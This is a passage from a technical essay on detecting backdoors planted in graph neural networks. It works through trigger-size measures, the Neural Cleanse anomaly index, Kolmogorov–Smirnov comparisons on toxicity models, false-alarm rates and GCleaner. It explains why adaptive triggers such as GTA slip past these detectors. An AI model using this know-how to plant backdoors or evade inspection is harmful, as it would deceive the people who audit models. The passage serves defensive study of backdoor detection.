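The methanol example again encodes each atom's type as a single 1 in one of three slots. It assumes that each node's vector also has one entry for every node in the trigger, with a 1 for a bond and a 0 for no bond. Bonds to the rest of the molecule stay as they are and don't count toward the size of the change.

Suppose the trigger is a triangle of three oxygens, and the search tries it on two of the carbon's hydrogens and the carbon between them. These atoms form a path, hydrogen–carbon–hydrogen. Turning the path into a triangle adds a bond between the two hydrogens:

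$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 1&0&1\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1\\ 1&0&1\\ 1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new bond changes two entries from 0 to 1, one in each hydrogen's row, so it adds 2 to the total. Changing an atom's type also adds 2, so turning all three atoms into oxygens adds 6, which brings the total to 8.

Placing the trigger on the path hydrogen–carbon–oxygen requires a smaller change. One atom there is already an oxygen, so the type changes add only 4 and the total falls to 6. Methanol has no second oxygen, so no placement has a lower total. If the model still doesn't output class $y$ after this replacement, the search has to accept a placement with a higher total or try another trigger.

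The measured change can also depend on how the search matches the trigger's nodes to the graph's nodes. Suppose the trigger is a triangle with one carbon, one oxygen and one hydrogen, and the search puts it on a hydrogen–carbon–oxygen path. Matching each atom to one of the same type adds only the new bond to the measured change. Matching carbon to hydrogen, oxygen to carbon and hydrogen to oxygen adds another 6, although the resulting triangle contains the same atoms. The number of possible matchings grows from 6 for three nodes to 720 for six.

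The bond counts as 2 changes because the matrix records it once from each end. In a directed graph, such as a call graph, a new edge changes one entry and counts as 1. An inspector could also count each undirected edge once, which would halve the weight of connections relative to features. Either convention is reasonable, but the inspector has to use the same one for every class and every model.

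This encoding can also measure triggers that add nodes. If a missing node counts as a row of zeros, attaching a new oxygen with one bond is a change of 3 (1 for its type and 2 for the bond), compared with 2 for turning an existing hydrogen into an oxygen.

### Features on different scales

Atom types and bonds are both written in zeros and ones, so changes to them are comparable in size. Other features may use a different scale. Suppose a node in a program's call graph has a feature that counts how often the program calls it, and a trigger raises this count from 10 to 60. That change adds 50 to the measured size of the trigger, while all the edges that a three-node trigger could add or remove in an undirected graph contribute at most 6. The feature dominates the measurement, and the search will avoid changing it even if a change of 50 calls is trivial for that program.

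The scale can even affect which class looks suspicious. Suppose the smallest change that flips predictions to class A adds one undirected edge, which has a size of 2, and the smallest change that flips them to class B raises a call count by 50. Class A looks far easier to reach. If the inspector divides the counts by 1,000, because that is their normal range, the change for class B has a size of only 0.05, and class B looks easier to reach even though the model is the same.

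The test must therefore specify how features are scaled. The inspector can divide each feature by its range or its standard deviation in clean data, but should choose the scale before running the search. Choosing it after seeing the results would allow the inspector to produce almost any ranking.

Binary features avoid the problem of units, but when there are many of them, feature changes can still outweigh edge changes in the total size of the change. Changing 100 yes-or-no features on one node adds 100 to the total. An inspector who cares about both can report the feature and edge changes separately, along with the total.

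### Shared and adaptive searches

Since Xi and colleagues studied attacks with different amounts of freedom, they ran the search in three settings. In the shared setting, every graph gets the same edges and features. In the mixed setting, the edges stay the same but the features may differ from graph to graph. In the adaptive setting, both may differ.

The formula for the MPC above describes the shared setting. To write all three, let $a$ stand for the trigger's edges and $x$ for its features. Let $c(G; a, x)$ be the lowest cost of putting that trigger into graph $G$ so that the model outputs $y$, and let it be infinite if no placement works. The costs are

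$$C_{\text{shared}} = \min_{a,x} \sum_G c(G; a, x),$$

$$C_{\text{mixed}} = \min_{a} \sum_G \min_{x} c(G; a, x),$$

$$C_{\text{adaptive}} = \sum_G \min_{a,x} c(G; a, x).$$

If the searches are exact and use the same graphs, trigger size and candidate triggers, then

$$C_{\text{adaptive}} \le C_{\text{mixed}} \le C_{\text{shared}}.$$

To see why, let $(a^*, x^*)$ be the best shared trigger. The mixed search can always choose the edges $a^*$ and give every graph the features $x^*$, which costs exactly $C_{\text{shared}}$. For each graph,

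$$\min_x c(G; a^*, x) \le c(G; a^*, x^*),$$

and adding these up over the graphs gives $C_{\text{mixed}} \le C_{\text{shared}}$. In the same way, the adaptive search can copy whatever the mixed search chose for each graph, so it can't cost more than the mixed search.

Suppose there are only two graphs and two possible triggers, A and B. Trigger A requires a change of size 2 on the first graph and 8 on the second, while trigger B requires 7 and 4. A shared search has to use the same trigger on both graphs, so it uses A, for a total of 10. An adaptive search uses A on the first graph and B on the second, for a total of 6.

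The proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so it applies equally to benign and backdoored models. Xi and colleagues found that the change needed to flip predictions shrank as the search became more adaptive, on every model they inspected. A small adaptive change, or a drop in size from the shared change to the adaptive one, is therefore not evidence of a backdoor by itself. The inspector has to compare classes within one setting, ideally also against a benign model measured in the same setting.

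The adaptive search also solves a separate problem for each graph and sums the results, so the best change for one molecule has no influence on the best change for the next. For each graph, it looks for the smallest adversarial example within $n$ nodes, which exists whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The shared search is closer to the original idea of Neural Cleanse because it looks for one change that works on every graph.

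The same small change can flip a model's predictions for many targets even if the model has no backdoor. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang (2021) studied attacks that reuse a small set of "anchor" nodes against many targets. On Cora, a graph of 2,708 nodes, attacks with as few as six anchor nodes succeeded more than 80% of the time against four graph models. The task was node classification, so these numbers don't carry over directly to a test on molecules. Still, the result weakens the assumption that such a shortcut must come from a planted backdoor.

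Trigger size affects adaptive and shared searches differently. An adaptive search with four nodes can do anything that a search with three can, because it can replace the fourth node with an exact copy of itself. The smallest change it needs therefore never grows as the limit increases, as long as the graphs have enough nodes. A shared search has no such guarantee, because it must give the fourth node the same features and edges in every graph, which may require extra changes in most of them. Neural Cleanse avoids this problem because its mask can switch off any pixel the patch does not need. On graphs, an inspector using a shared search should try several sizes.

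### Why a real search gives only an upper bound

If a search finds a trigger that satisfies the constraint, the true minimum is at most that trigger's size. Failing to find a smaller one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed it. The measured MPC is the true minimum plus an unknown error, which may be larger for one class than for another.

Edges are one source of this error because gradient descent adjusts a trigger in small steps, but a bond is either present or absent. A common solution is to let each edge take a value between 0 and 1 during the search and round it afterwards. Suppose the search settles on 0.4 for a new bond, which counts as a change of 0.8 under the encoding above. Rounding down removes the bond, and the model may return to its original prediction. Rounding up keeps the bond but increases the change to 2. Neither result is necessarily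 the smallest trigger that uses whole edges.

The number of possible placements also makes the search difficult. A molecule with 19 atoms, about the average in the toxicity dataset, contains 969 different groups of three atoms. Testing one candidate trigger in every position on 100 such molecules takes 96,900 runs of the model, before trying different matchings. An average graph in the Android dataset, with 5,736 nodes, contains about 31 billion groups of three. A practical search can test only some of these positions, so it may miss the one that requires the smallest change.

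The inspector also has to decide how often a trigger must work. The formula for the MPC requires every graph to end up in class $y$, so a single graph that is hard to flip can determine the result. Suppose one trigger flips 96 of 100 graphs with an average change of 6, and the smallest average change that flips all 100 is 14. A threshold of 95% gives a result of 6, while a threshold of 99% may give one as high as 14.

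A strict threshold can exclude the attacker's own trigger. On the toxicity task, the shared triggers BL-I and BL-II succeeded less than 90% of the time when the attacker had 1% of the data. They would fail a requirement to move 99% of the graphs to the target class if placed where the attacker put them. The search can try other placements and triggers, but the smallest change it needs for the target class is no longer guaranteed to be as small as the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues report that their results on images were not sensitive to the threshold, but their planted triggers succeeded at least 97% of the time, so that finding may not extend to weaker triggers on graphs.

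Many searches, including Neural Cleanse, replace the strict constraint with a penalty, which complicates the comparison between shared and adaptive trigger sizes. Suppose a shared search ends with a classification error of 3 and a trigger size of 4, for a combined score of 7 when $\lambda$ is 1. An adaptive search might reach an error of 0.5 and a trigger size of 6. Its combined score of 6.5 is better, as expected, but its trigger is larger. The smallest adaptive trigger is guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest shared one only when both searches have to meet the same success requirement.

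An inspector can check an adaptive search by comparing it with a shared one under the same requirement. If the adaptive search returns a larger change, it has missed a smaller solution available to it. Starting the adaptive search from the best shared trigger prevents this failure. Running each search several times from different starting points and keeping the smallest change also helps, provided every class gets the same number of attempts.

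Searches can perform badly even on images, where the patch stays in one place and there are no graph edges to round. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran Neural Cleanse on four large network architectures, each trained on two image datasets. The triggers were simple white shapes that covered 3.5% of the image and succeeded more than 99% of the time. Under Neural Cleanse's assumptions, these backdoors should have been easy to find.

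The method distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two others and passed both in the remaining five. The gap between clean and backdoored models tended to shrink as the networks became deeper. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the more abstract features in deep networks make the trigger harder to reconstruct. If so, a small change could still flip predictions to the target class, but the search failed to find it. They don't prove this, and part of the problem could be that small changes could also flip predictions to other classes.

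### Searching for similar outputs instead of a small change

In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) present GCleaner, which reconstructs a trigger before repairing a backdoored GNN. They argue that the smallest change that moves a graph into the target class may differ from the pattern the model learned. GCleaner instead looks for a subgraph, whatever its size, that makes the network produce similar vectors for different graphs.

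The idea comes from the effect of a trigger on the cosine similarity between graphs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Adding a trigger raised the average similarity from 0.372 to 0.415 in a clean model and from 0.471 to 0.793 in a model backdoored with GTA. Three other attacks, including the random-subgraph attack by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, brought it to between 0.874 and 0.914. The backdoored models had learned to respond to the trigger and largely disregard the rest of the graph.

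GCleaner first uses an explainability tool to find the nodes that contribute least to each graph's classification. A small neural network, the generator, takes the features of these nodes and produces replacement nodes with new features and edges. GCleaner compares the vectors that the GNN produces for different altered graphs and adjusts the generator until their average similarity passes a set threshold. It rounds the edges to 0 or 1 whenever it tests a trigger, but uses the unrounded values to work out the next adjustment.

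Replacing unimportant nodes makes the test more demanding, because the nodes that normally decide the classification are still present and the trigger has to outweigh them. If the search replaced the important nodes, the prediction might change simply because the evidence for the correct class was gone.

The inspector chooses the number of trigger nodes in advance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the exact number matters little, because repeated aggregation combines the trigger's nodes into one overall signal. GCleaner has no candidate class to choose, so it needs only one search, while the MPC needs one per class. The generator works from each graph's own nodes, so the trigger that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe as universal can be a different subgraph for different graphs, as long as the vectors are alike.

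With GNNExplainer, the default explainability tool, the recovered triggers succeeded 98.35% of the time on the random-subgraph backdoor, 100% on GTA, and 97.73% and 79.66% on the two other attacks. Their effect on the network was only moderately close to that of the original triggers, with a similarity of 0.624 to 0.687 between the vectors that the two produced.

Placing the triggers at random gave success rates of 82.20% to 100%, nearly as good. On GTA, the vectors were also closer to the original trigger's, at 0.814. But these triggers were less useful for the repair that followed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that random placement can lead the search to a natural weakness in the model that has little to do with the backdoor, so a high success rate doesn't establish that a search has recovered the attacker's trigger.

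GCleaner's output can't replace the MPC in a comparison between classes, because nothing in its objective keeps the change small. When features have no upper limit, a large change could produce high similarity even without a backdoor. In the plain averaging network from the methanol example, replacing half of a molecule's atoms with nodes whose oxygen entry is 1,000 would make the average point in nearly the same direction for every molecule, so the similarity would be close to 1. To use similarity as a test, an inspector would have to restrict the features to realistic values and run the same search on a benign model. The clean model's 0.415 is not enough as a baseline, since a search designed to increase similarity could well push it higher.

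## Turning the measurements into a verdict

Some class will always require the smallest trigger, even in a benign model. The inspector therefore needs a rule for deciding when the smallest trigger size is suspiciously small.

### The anomaly index

Neural Cleanse compares each cost with the median. Write $c_1, \ldots, c_N$ for the costs of the $N$ classes and $m$ for their median. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances $|c_i - m|$, so it measures how far a typical class lies from the middle. The anomaly index of class $i$ is

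$$\text{AI}_i = \frac{|c_i - m|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

Wang and colleagues treat a class as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and its trigger size is below the median. The second condition excludes classes with unusually large triggers.

Suppose a model has four classes with measured trigger sizes of 12, 40, 44 and 50. The median is 42, and the distances from it are 30, 2, 2 and 8. The median of these distances is 5, so the class with the smallest trigger scores 30 / (1.4826 × 5) = 4.05 and the test flags it. A rule based on the mean and standard deviation would miss this class, because its small trigger size pulls down the mean and inflates the standard deviation, leaving it only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

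The constant 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the measurements follow a normal distribution. The threshold is 2 because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean. That 95% is the share of ordinary classes that score below 2, not the share of high-scoring classes that are backdoored. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Wang and colleagues that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, or the stronger claim of Qiu and colleagues that a model with such a class is more than 95% likely to be backdoored.

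The test flags only unusually small triggers, so if trigger sizes are normally distributed, it should flag about 2.3% of ordinary classes by chance. A clean model with ten classes and independent trigger sizes would have roughly a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. With 1,283 classes, as in one of Wang and colleagues' face-recognition tasks, the expected number of false alarms is about 29.

For that task, the test flagged 23 ordinary classes as well as the real target in the backdoored model, but no classes in the clean model. The normal distribution therefore predicts the false-alarm rate poorly, and an inspector has to measure the rate on real models.

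One reason is that trigger sizes can't be negative, which limits how high a class with a small trigger can score. If the median size is 40 and the MAD is 14, even a class with a trigger size of zero scores only 40 / (1.4826 × 14) = 1.93. When trigger sizes vary this much among ordinary classes, the test can't flag any class for having too small a trigger.

### Binary classifiers and models with several targets

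With two classes, the index is useless. Let the costs be $t_1 < t_2$. The median is halfway between them, so both lie at the same distance from it, $(t_2 - t_1)/2$. That distance is also the MAD, and

$$\text{AI} = \frac{(t_2-t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2-t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67.$$

With two classes, trigger sizes of 1 and 1,000 give the same index as trigger sizes of 40 and 41. Qiu and colleagues, who proved this, point out that Neural Cleanse will therefore never flag a binary classifier. This matters for GNNs because five of the seven datasets that Xi and colleagues use have only two classes.

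Three classes are enough for the index to vary, but a class can then be flagged over a trivial difference. Suppose the measurements are 38, 41 and 42. Their distances from the median are 3, 0 and 1, so the MAD is 1 and the class with the lowest measurement scores 2.02. The test flags that class even though its measurement is only 7% below the median.

Having several targets causes the opposite error. If an attacker plants backdoors in two classes of the four-class model, the measured trigger sizes might be 12, 14, 44 and 50. The median falls to 29 and the MAD rises to 16, so the class with the smallest trigger now scores 17 / (1.4826 × 16) = 0.72. The test misses both targets, although their triggers are still far smaller than those of the two ordinary classes.

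The index can handle several targets if they are a clear minority. If ten classes have trigger sizes of 12, 13, 14, 40, 42, 43, 44, 45, 47 and 50, the three smallest all score above 5. If five of the ten sizes were between 12 and 16 and the others between 43 and 50, the median would fall between the two groups and no class would score close to 2. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are free of backdoors, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't risk detection by planting many. The attack by Khan and colleagues violates this assumption by giving each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own trigger.

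In one experiment on images, Neural Cleanse had mixed results against models with several targets. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022) hides a separate trigger, with its own target class, in each colour channel of an image. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model's highest anomaly index was 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse correctly identified the model as backdoored, but it found only two of the three targets and also flagged a class that was not a target.

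The number of targets can't fully explain these results. In another version of the attack, all three channels had to carry triggers to activate a single target, and the highest index on CIFAR-10 was just 0.81. The triggers make faint changes across the image, unlike the small patch that Neural Cleanse looks for.

The underlying problem is that the other classes serve as the sample of normal behaviour, a point Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) make about the whole family of methods in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. An earlier method by Xiang's group takes a separate measurement for every pair of source and target classes, which yields 90 measurements with ten classes but only two with two classes.

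### The experiment on toxic molecules

Xi and colleagues ran their inspection test on a binary task, so they compared the full distributions of costs instead of computing an anomaly index. They sampled 100 molecules from each class and used the GNN that had been pre-trained on ChEMBL and adapted to the toxicity dataset.

They inspected four models: one benign GNN and one backdoored by each of the BL-I, BL-II and GTA attacks. All three attacks targeted class 1. They ran the shared, mixed and adaptive searches on every model, once into each of the two classes. This gives 24 sets of measurements, with one measurement per molecule in each set.

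The costs differed between the two classes even in the benign model, which Xi and colleagues attribute to natural differences in the data. The difference was clear in the BL-I and BL-II models, whereas the pattern for GTA looked much like the benign one. The researchers checked these impressions with a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two classes within each model.

For each class, the test uses a curve $F_y(t)$, the share of graphs that the search can move into class $y$ at a cost of $t$ or less. The curve for a cheaper class rises sooner. Suppose five molecules cost 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 to move into class 0, and another five cost 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 to move into class 1. At a cost of 7, the search can move four of the five into class 0 but only one of the five into class 1, so the gap between the curves is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other cost gives a larger gap, so 0.6 is the test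 statistic:

$$D = \max_t \big[F_0(t) - F_1(t)\big].$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of costs came from the same distribution. For samples of size $n_0$ and $n_1$, it is approximately

$$p \approx \exp\left(-2\,\frac{n_0 n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,D^2\right),$$

which becomes $\exp(-100D^2)$ with 100 costs per class. Xi and colleagues published only the p-values, but this formula can turn them back into approximate gaps. For the benign model under the shared search, $p = 2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ gives $D = \sqrt{19.77/100} \approx 0.44$. In the table, the approximate gap follows each published p-value in brackets.

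| Search | Benign | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ (0.44) | 1.0 (0) | 0.18 (0.13) | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ (0.38) |
| Mixed | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ (0.49) | 1.0 (0) | 0.26 (0.12) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ (0.54) |
| Adaptive | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ (0.33) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.084 (0.16) | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ (0.26) |

The gaps are correct only if the search produced a cost for all 100 molecules in each direction. If it failed on some, the true gaps would be slightly larger.

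In the benign model, class 0 is considerably easier to reach than class 1. At some perturbation size, the shared search can move 44 percentage points more of its sample into class 0. This advantage disappears in the BL-I model.

### A null hypothesis that favours suspicion

A statistical test checks whether the data contradict a null hypothesis. An inspector's null hypothesis would normally be that the suspected class has no lower a cost than the other, so a small p-value would be evidence of a backdoor. Xi and colleagues instead used the null hypothesis that the target class has a "significantly lower" cost, so a small p-value counts against a backdoor.

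The hypothesis the test uses can't include the word "significantly". SciPy, a scientific library for Python, lets users choose the direction of the test. Under the one-sided null, as defined in the documentation for the database ClickHouse, one curve is at least as high as the other everywhere. This also holds when the curves are identical, so a model whose two classes are equally hard to reach would satisfy it.

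Xi and colleagues correctly write that the large p-values for BL-I and BL-II give no support for rejecting the null. But failing to reject it doesn't show that the target class needs a smaller trigger, let alone that someone planted a backdoor. The evidence that BL-I and BL-II reduced the trigger size needed for the target class comes from the visible difference in trigger size between the two classes, together with the p-values.

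If an inspector treated a large p-value as a warning, collecting less data would make every model look more suspicious. With only five graphs per class, a gap of 0.4, close to the benign model's, would give a p-value of nearly 0.5, which is larger than any of the three p-values for BL-II.

Xi and colleagues also knew the target was class 1 and tested only that class. A real inspector would have to consider both classes. If the inspector suspected class 0 in the benign model and tested the null that class 0 needs smaller triggers, the relevant gap would be the largest amount by which $F_1$ rises above $F_0$. Unless the two curves cross, that gap is zero and the p-value is 1.0, the same result that BL-I gave for its real target, so the benign model would look just as suspicious as the backdoored one.

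This is an inference from the published table, because Xi and colleagues report the test in only one direction. The curves might cross if, for example, class 1 were easier to reach for the easiest molecules and class 0 were easier to reach for the rest.

Using the more usual null hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. To test whether class 0 needs suspiciously small triggers, the inspector would take as the null hypothesis that $F_0$ never rises above $F_1$. Xi and colleagues tested this same hypothesis, so their p-values apply directly, whether or not the curves cross. The benign model's p-value of $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ is then overwhelming evidence that class 0 needs smaller triggers, and an inspector who took that as a sign of a backdoor would raise a false alarm. The inspector would also flag the GTA model, but would blame the wrong class.

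Class imbalance, rather than a backdoor, could plausibly explain why class 0 is easier to reach, since it contains 8,982 of the 10,315 molecules (87%). A network trained mostly on one class may be more likely to predict it, as Zhang and colleagues suggested when random subgraphs pushed a clean model's predictions towards the largest class.

Xi and colleagues always made the smallest class the target, so in this experiment a backdoor had to work against the model's natural tendency, which made its effect on the ranking easy to see. If the attacker had chosen class 0, it would have been the easier class to reach in both the benign and the backdoored models. Comparing the two classes within a single model could not then have shown whether that model was backdoored.

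### Comparing with benign models

A comparison with the benign model avoids this problem, because natural differences between the classes should appear in both models. Under the shared search, class 0's advantage is 0.44 in the benign model. BL-I eliminates this advantage, BL-II reduces it by 0.31, and GTA reduces it by only 0.06. Under the mixed search, BL-I reduces the advantage by 0.49 and BL-II by 0.37, but it is slightly larger under GTA than in the benign model.

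The adaptive search gives every graph its own trigger, as GTA does, but it reduces class 0's advantage for GTA by only 0.07 relative to the benign model. It is also worse than the non-adaptive search at revealing shared triggers, with reductions of 0.20 for BL-I and 0.17 for BL-II. An inspector who ran only the adaptive search would therefore lose much of the evidence against the simpler attacks and gain very little against GTA.

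The differences for GTA are too small to interpret. With 100 graphs, each measured curve could be off by up to about 0.14 under a standard 95% bound. If Xi and colleagues used the same molecules for every model, some of these errors would cancel out, but the published p-values can't be used to compare the models molecule by molecule. The p-values do support Xi and colleagues' conclusion that costs did not expose GTA, at least in this model.

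A more serious limitation is that all of these p-values measure variation between molecules, not between models. Retraining the same benign network with a different random seed might change the gap by 0.06, or by 0.3. Testing 100 molecules measures one model fairly precisely, but it doesn't show how much benign models differ. The measurements from a shared search also depend on the one trigger it finds. If a second run found a different trigger, all 100 measurements might shift together.

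The inspector needs several benign models to measure how much they differ. For each one, the inspector could divide the median trigger size needed to reach class 1 by the median needed to reach class 0. Suppose this ratio is between 1.3 and 1.6 in the benign models and 0.8 in the inspected model. Class 1 is then unusually easy to reach in the inspected model, although a ratio of 0.8 might be normal for another dataset.

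The number of reference models limits how strong this evidence can be. If the inspected model is benign and otherwise just like $r$ benign reference models, each of the $r+1$ models is equally likely to have the lowest ratio. The inspected one will have it by chance with probability

$$\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

With a single reference model, as in the experiment, this probability is one half. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 references. An inspector who doesn't know the target class must also watch for an unusually high ratio, which would point to class 0 as the target. Checking for both doubles the probability of a false alarm, so keeping it at 5% takes 39 references.

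The reference models should match the inspected one in architecture, training data and fine-tuning. Pre-training 39 separate networks on 456,000 molecules each could be very expensive. The inspector could instead fine-tune one trusted pre-trained network 39 times, but the resulting models would share that network's peculiarities. They would probably be more alike than independently trained models, so an ordinary model from another supplier could appear abnormal.

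Results on images suggest that reference models are worth having. Xiang and colleagues measured the size of recovered patches in many binary image classifiers, using the same L1 measure as Neural Cleanse. Patch size generally separated target classes from ordinary ones when all the classifiers were trained on the same dataset with the same setup. But no single threshold worked across datasets, partly because larger images need larger patches. With graphs, differences in trigger size, feature scaling and number of features would cause the same difficulty.

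### Judging each class without a reference model

Xiang and colleagues designed a method for inspecting a binary classifier without benign models to compare it with. The method finds a small change that flips one image's prediction, then applies the same change to other images from that class. If the model has a shared trigger, the change should often flip their predictions too.

For images of class $i$, the expected transferability $\text{ET}_i$ is the probability that a change found for one random image $X$ also flips another random image $Y$. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that the changes work in both directions, from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $X$, and let $P_{\text{neither}}$ be the probability that they work in neither. Since $X$ and $Y$ come from the same distribution, each direction succeeds with probability $\text{ET}_i$. Adding the two directions counts a pair twice when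 both succeed, so

$$2\,\text{ET}_i = 1 + P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}.$$

$\text{ET}_i$ is therefore above one half exactly when changes are more likely to transfer both ways than neither way. Xiang and colleagues argue that in a clean model most pairs transfer neither way, because the smallest change for one image is usually specific to that image. A shared trigger works on both images, which pushes $\text{ET}_i$ above one half. This gives each class a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on what is normal for the other classes.

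An image may have several small changes that flip its predicted class, and one search finds only one of them. Xiang and colleagues therefore repeat the search from random starting points until four runs in a row flip no additional images. They need only 20 clean images per class in the binary tests.

The approach also works with several targets. On three multi-class datasets, models with one, two or three backdoors had maximum values between 0.65 and 0.99, while the clean models scored between 0 and 0.27. This test covered only nine backdoored models and three clean ones.

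Using the method on graphs would require a rule for moving a change from one graph to another, since their nodes don't correspond. The threshold of one half might also fail. Zang's anchor nodes flipped predictions for most of their targets in models with no backdoor, and changes that transfer so easily could push a benign GNN above one half. GTA could leave a backdoored GNN below one half, because a trigger fitted to one molecule may not work on another.

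### Counting errors across many models

An inspector relying on any of these tests needs to know how often it is wrong. Xiang and colleagues' main experiment is an example of the evidence needed. They created 145 binary tasks from six image datasets, trained a clean classifier for each task and another 250 backdoored classifiers, and applied the same threshold to every classifier.

One version of the search looks for faint changes added to the image. It found every target in 136 of 145 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. The other version looks for patches. It found every target in 103 of 105 backdoored models but also flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. An inspector who doesn't know the type of trigger would have to run both and accept the false alarms from either.

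Testing many clean models makes a result of zero false alarms much more informative. If a test flags none of $n$ independently trained clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 145 models this is about 2%. Wang and colleagues' original experiment had only five different clean models, because two of the six backdoored ones share a clean counterpart. The limit for five models is 45%. With one clean model, as in the toxicity experiment, the limit is 95%, so the result would barely constrain the false-alarm rate even if the inspector had fixed a rule in advance.

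A comparable study of GNNs would need many benign and backdoored models trained from different random seeds, and the largest class should sometimes be the target. The inspector should not know the target. The study should set its threshold using one group of benign models and count errors on another, because a threshold usually produces fewer errors on the models used to set it than on new ones. It should also report detection rates separately for shared and adaptive triggers, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

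Some studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable test, because an inspector with one model still has to decide which score is high enough to call it backdoored. Qiu and colleagues found that MNTD, a detector that trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models, achieved a good AUC but wasn't suitable for judging a single model.

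A brief search found no later study that repeats the MPC experiment on GNNs, so the evidence for the test still comes from four models and one binary task.

### How often an alarm is right

Even with known error rates, the meaning of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 1% of the models an inspector receives are backdoored, and the test detects 90% of those while flagging 5% of benign models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are backdoored and 9,900 are benign.

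| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. A flagged model is much more likely to be backdoored than a randomly chosen one, but it is still probably benign. A pass lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, provided the 90% detection rate applies to the triggers attackers actually use. If most of them use adaptive triggers the test can't find, a pass lowers the probability very little.

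The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of models are backdoored. If 20% were backdoored, perhaps because all the models came from a supplier already under suspicion, about 82% of alarms would be correct. At the original 1%, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the share of correct alarms from 15% to about 65%, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% raises it only to about 17%.

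A second test can also make an alarm more convincing if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 25 of the 495 benign ones among the 585 already flagged, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. Repeating the same search would not achieve this, because a class that is naturally easy to reach would probably trigger the alarm again.

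## Diagnosing missed backdoors and false alarms

Running the same search again tends to repeat the same mistake, so an inspector who doubts a result has to work out what could have gone wrong. The search may have covered the wrong kind of trigger, or covered the right kind and failed to find it. Even when the search works, the measured trigger size can be misleading, because small changes can move inputs into some classes even in a model without a backdoor.

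Apart from the toxicity experiment by Xi and colleagues, almost all the evidence on these failures comes from image classifiers and language models. Whether the proposed remedies work on GNNs is mostly an open question.

### Adaptive triggers

In the toxicity experiment, the backdoors with shared triggers changed which class was easier to reach, while GTA left the pattern much as it was in the benign model. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because Neural Cleanse relies on a single shortcut that leads every input to the target class, but GTA fits its trigger to each graph, so each graph may have its own shortcut.

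That would explain why the shared search missed GTA, but not why the adaptive search did, since the adaptive search can use a different trigger on every graph and could in principle find each graph's own shortcut.

The likely complication is that every graph already has adversarial examples. For graph $i$, let $a_i$ be the smallest change that flips the prediction without using the backdoor, and $b_i$ the smallest change that activates the backdoor. An exact adaptive search returns

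$$c_i = \min(a_i, b_i),$$

so the backdoor affects the measurement only where $b_i$ is smaller than $a_i$. Suppose five molecules have natural distances of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and an adaptive trigger costs 5 on each. The measured costs become 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The median doesn't move, and the average falls only from 5.4 to 4.4. A shared search on the benign model might need an average change of 14, because one trigger has to work on all five molecules. A planted shared trigger with a cost of 5 would then be obvious.

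The results for BL-I support this account. The adaptive search could have used BL-I's planted trigger on every graph, yet the backdoor changed the gap between the classes less than half as much as it did under the shared search. Smaller natural alternatives to the planted trigger would produce this result, although search errors may also have contributed.

GTA's triggers may not be small, either. The attack places its trigger where few edges need to change, but it also generates new features for the trigger nodes, and nothing in the training objective keeps these close to the old ones. In the methanol example, replacing a hydrogen's features (0, 1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) changes them by 1.5, so doing this to three hydrogens gives a total change of 4.5. Turning one hydrogen into an oxygen is a change of 2. If that smaller change already flips the prediction, the search may miss the planted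 trigger. This argument follows from the attack's design and still needs to be tested experimentally.

An inspector who optimised a trigger separately for each graph would find that small triggers work for every class of such a backdoored model, and that they differ between graphs. Searching for one trigger shared by all graphs would reveal nothing unusual. Many benign models would give the same results. The inspector could do better by searching for a trigger generator, a single small network that produces a trigger for any graph, fitting it on half of the clean graphs and testing it on the rest. GTA's own generator has to work on unfamiliar graphs, whereas separately optimised adversarial examples don't. GCleaner's generator reliably activated the GTA backdoor. But a generator might also learn to produce adversarial examples for a benign model, so the inspector would still need benign models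 for comparison.

### Triggers made only of edges

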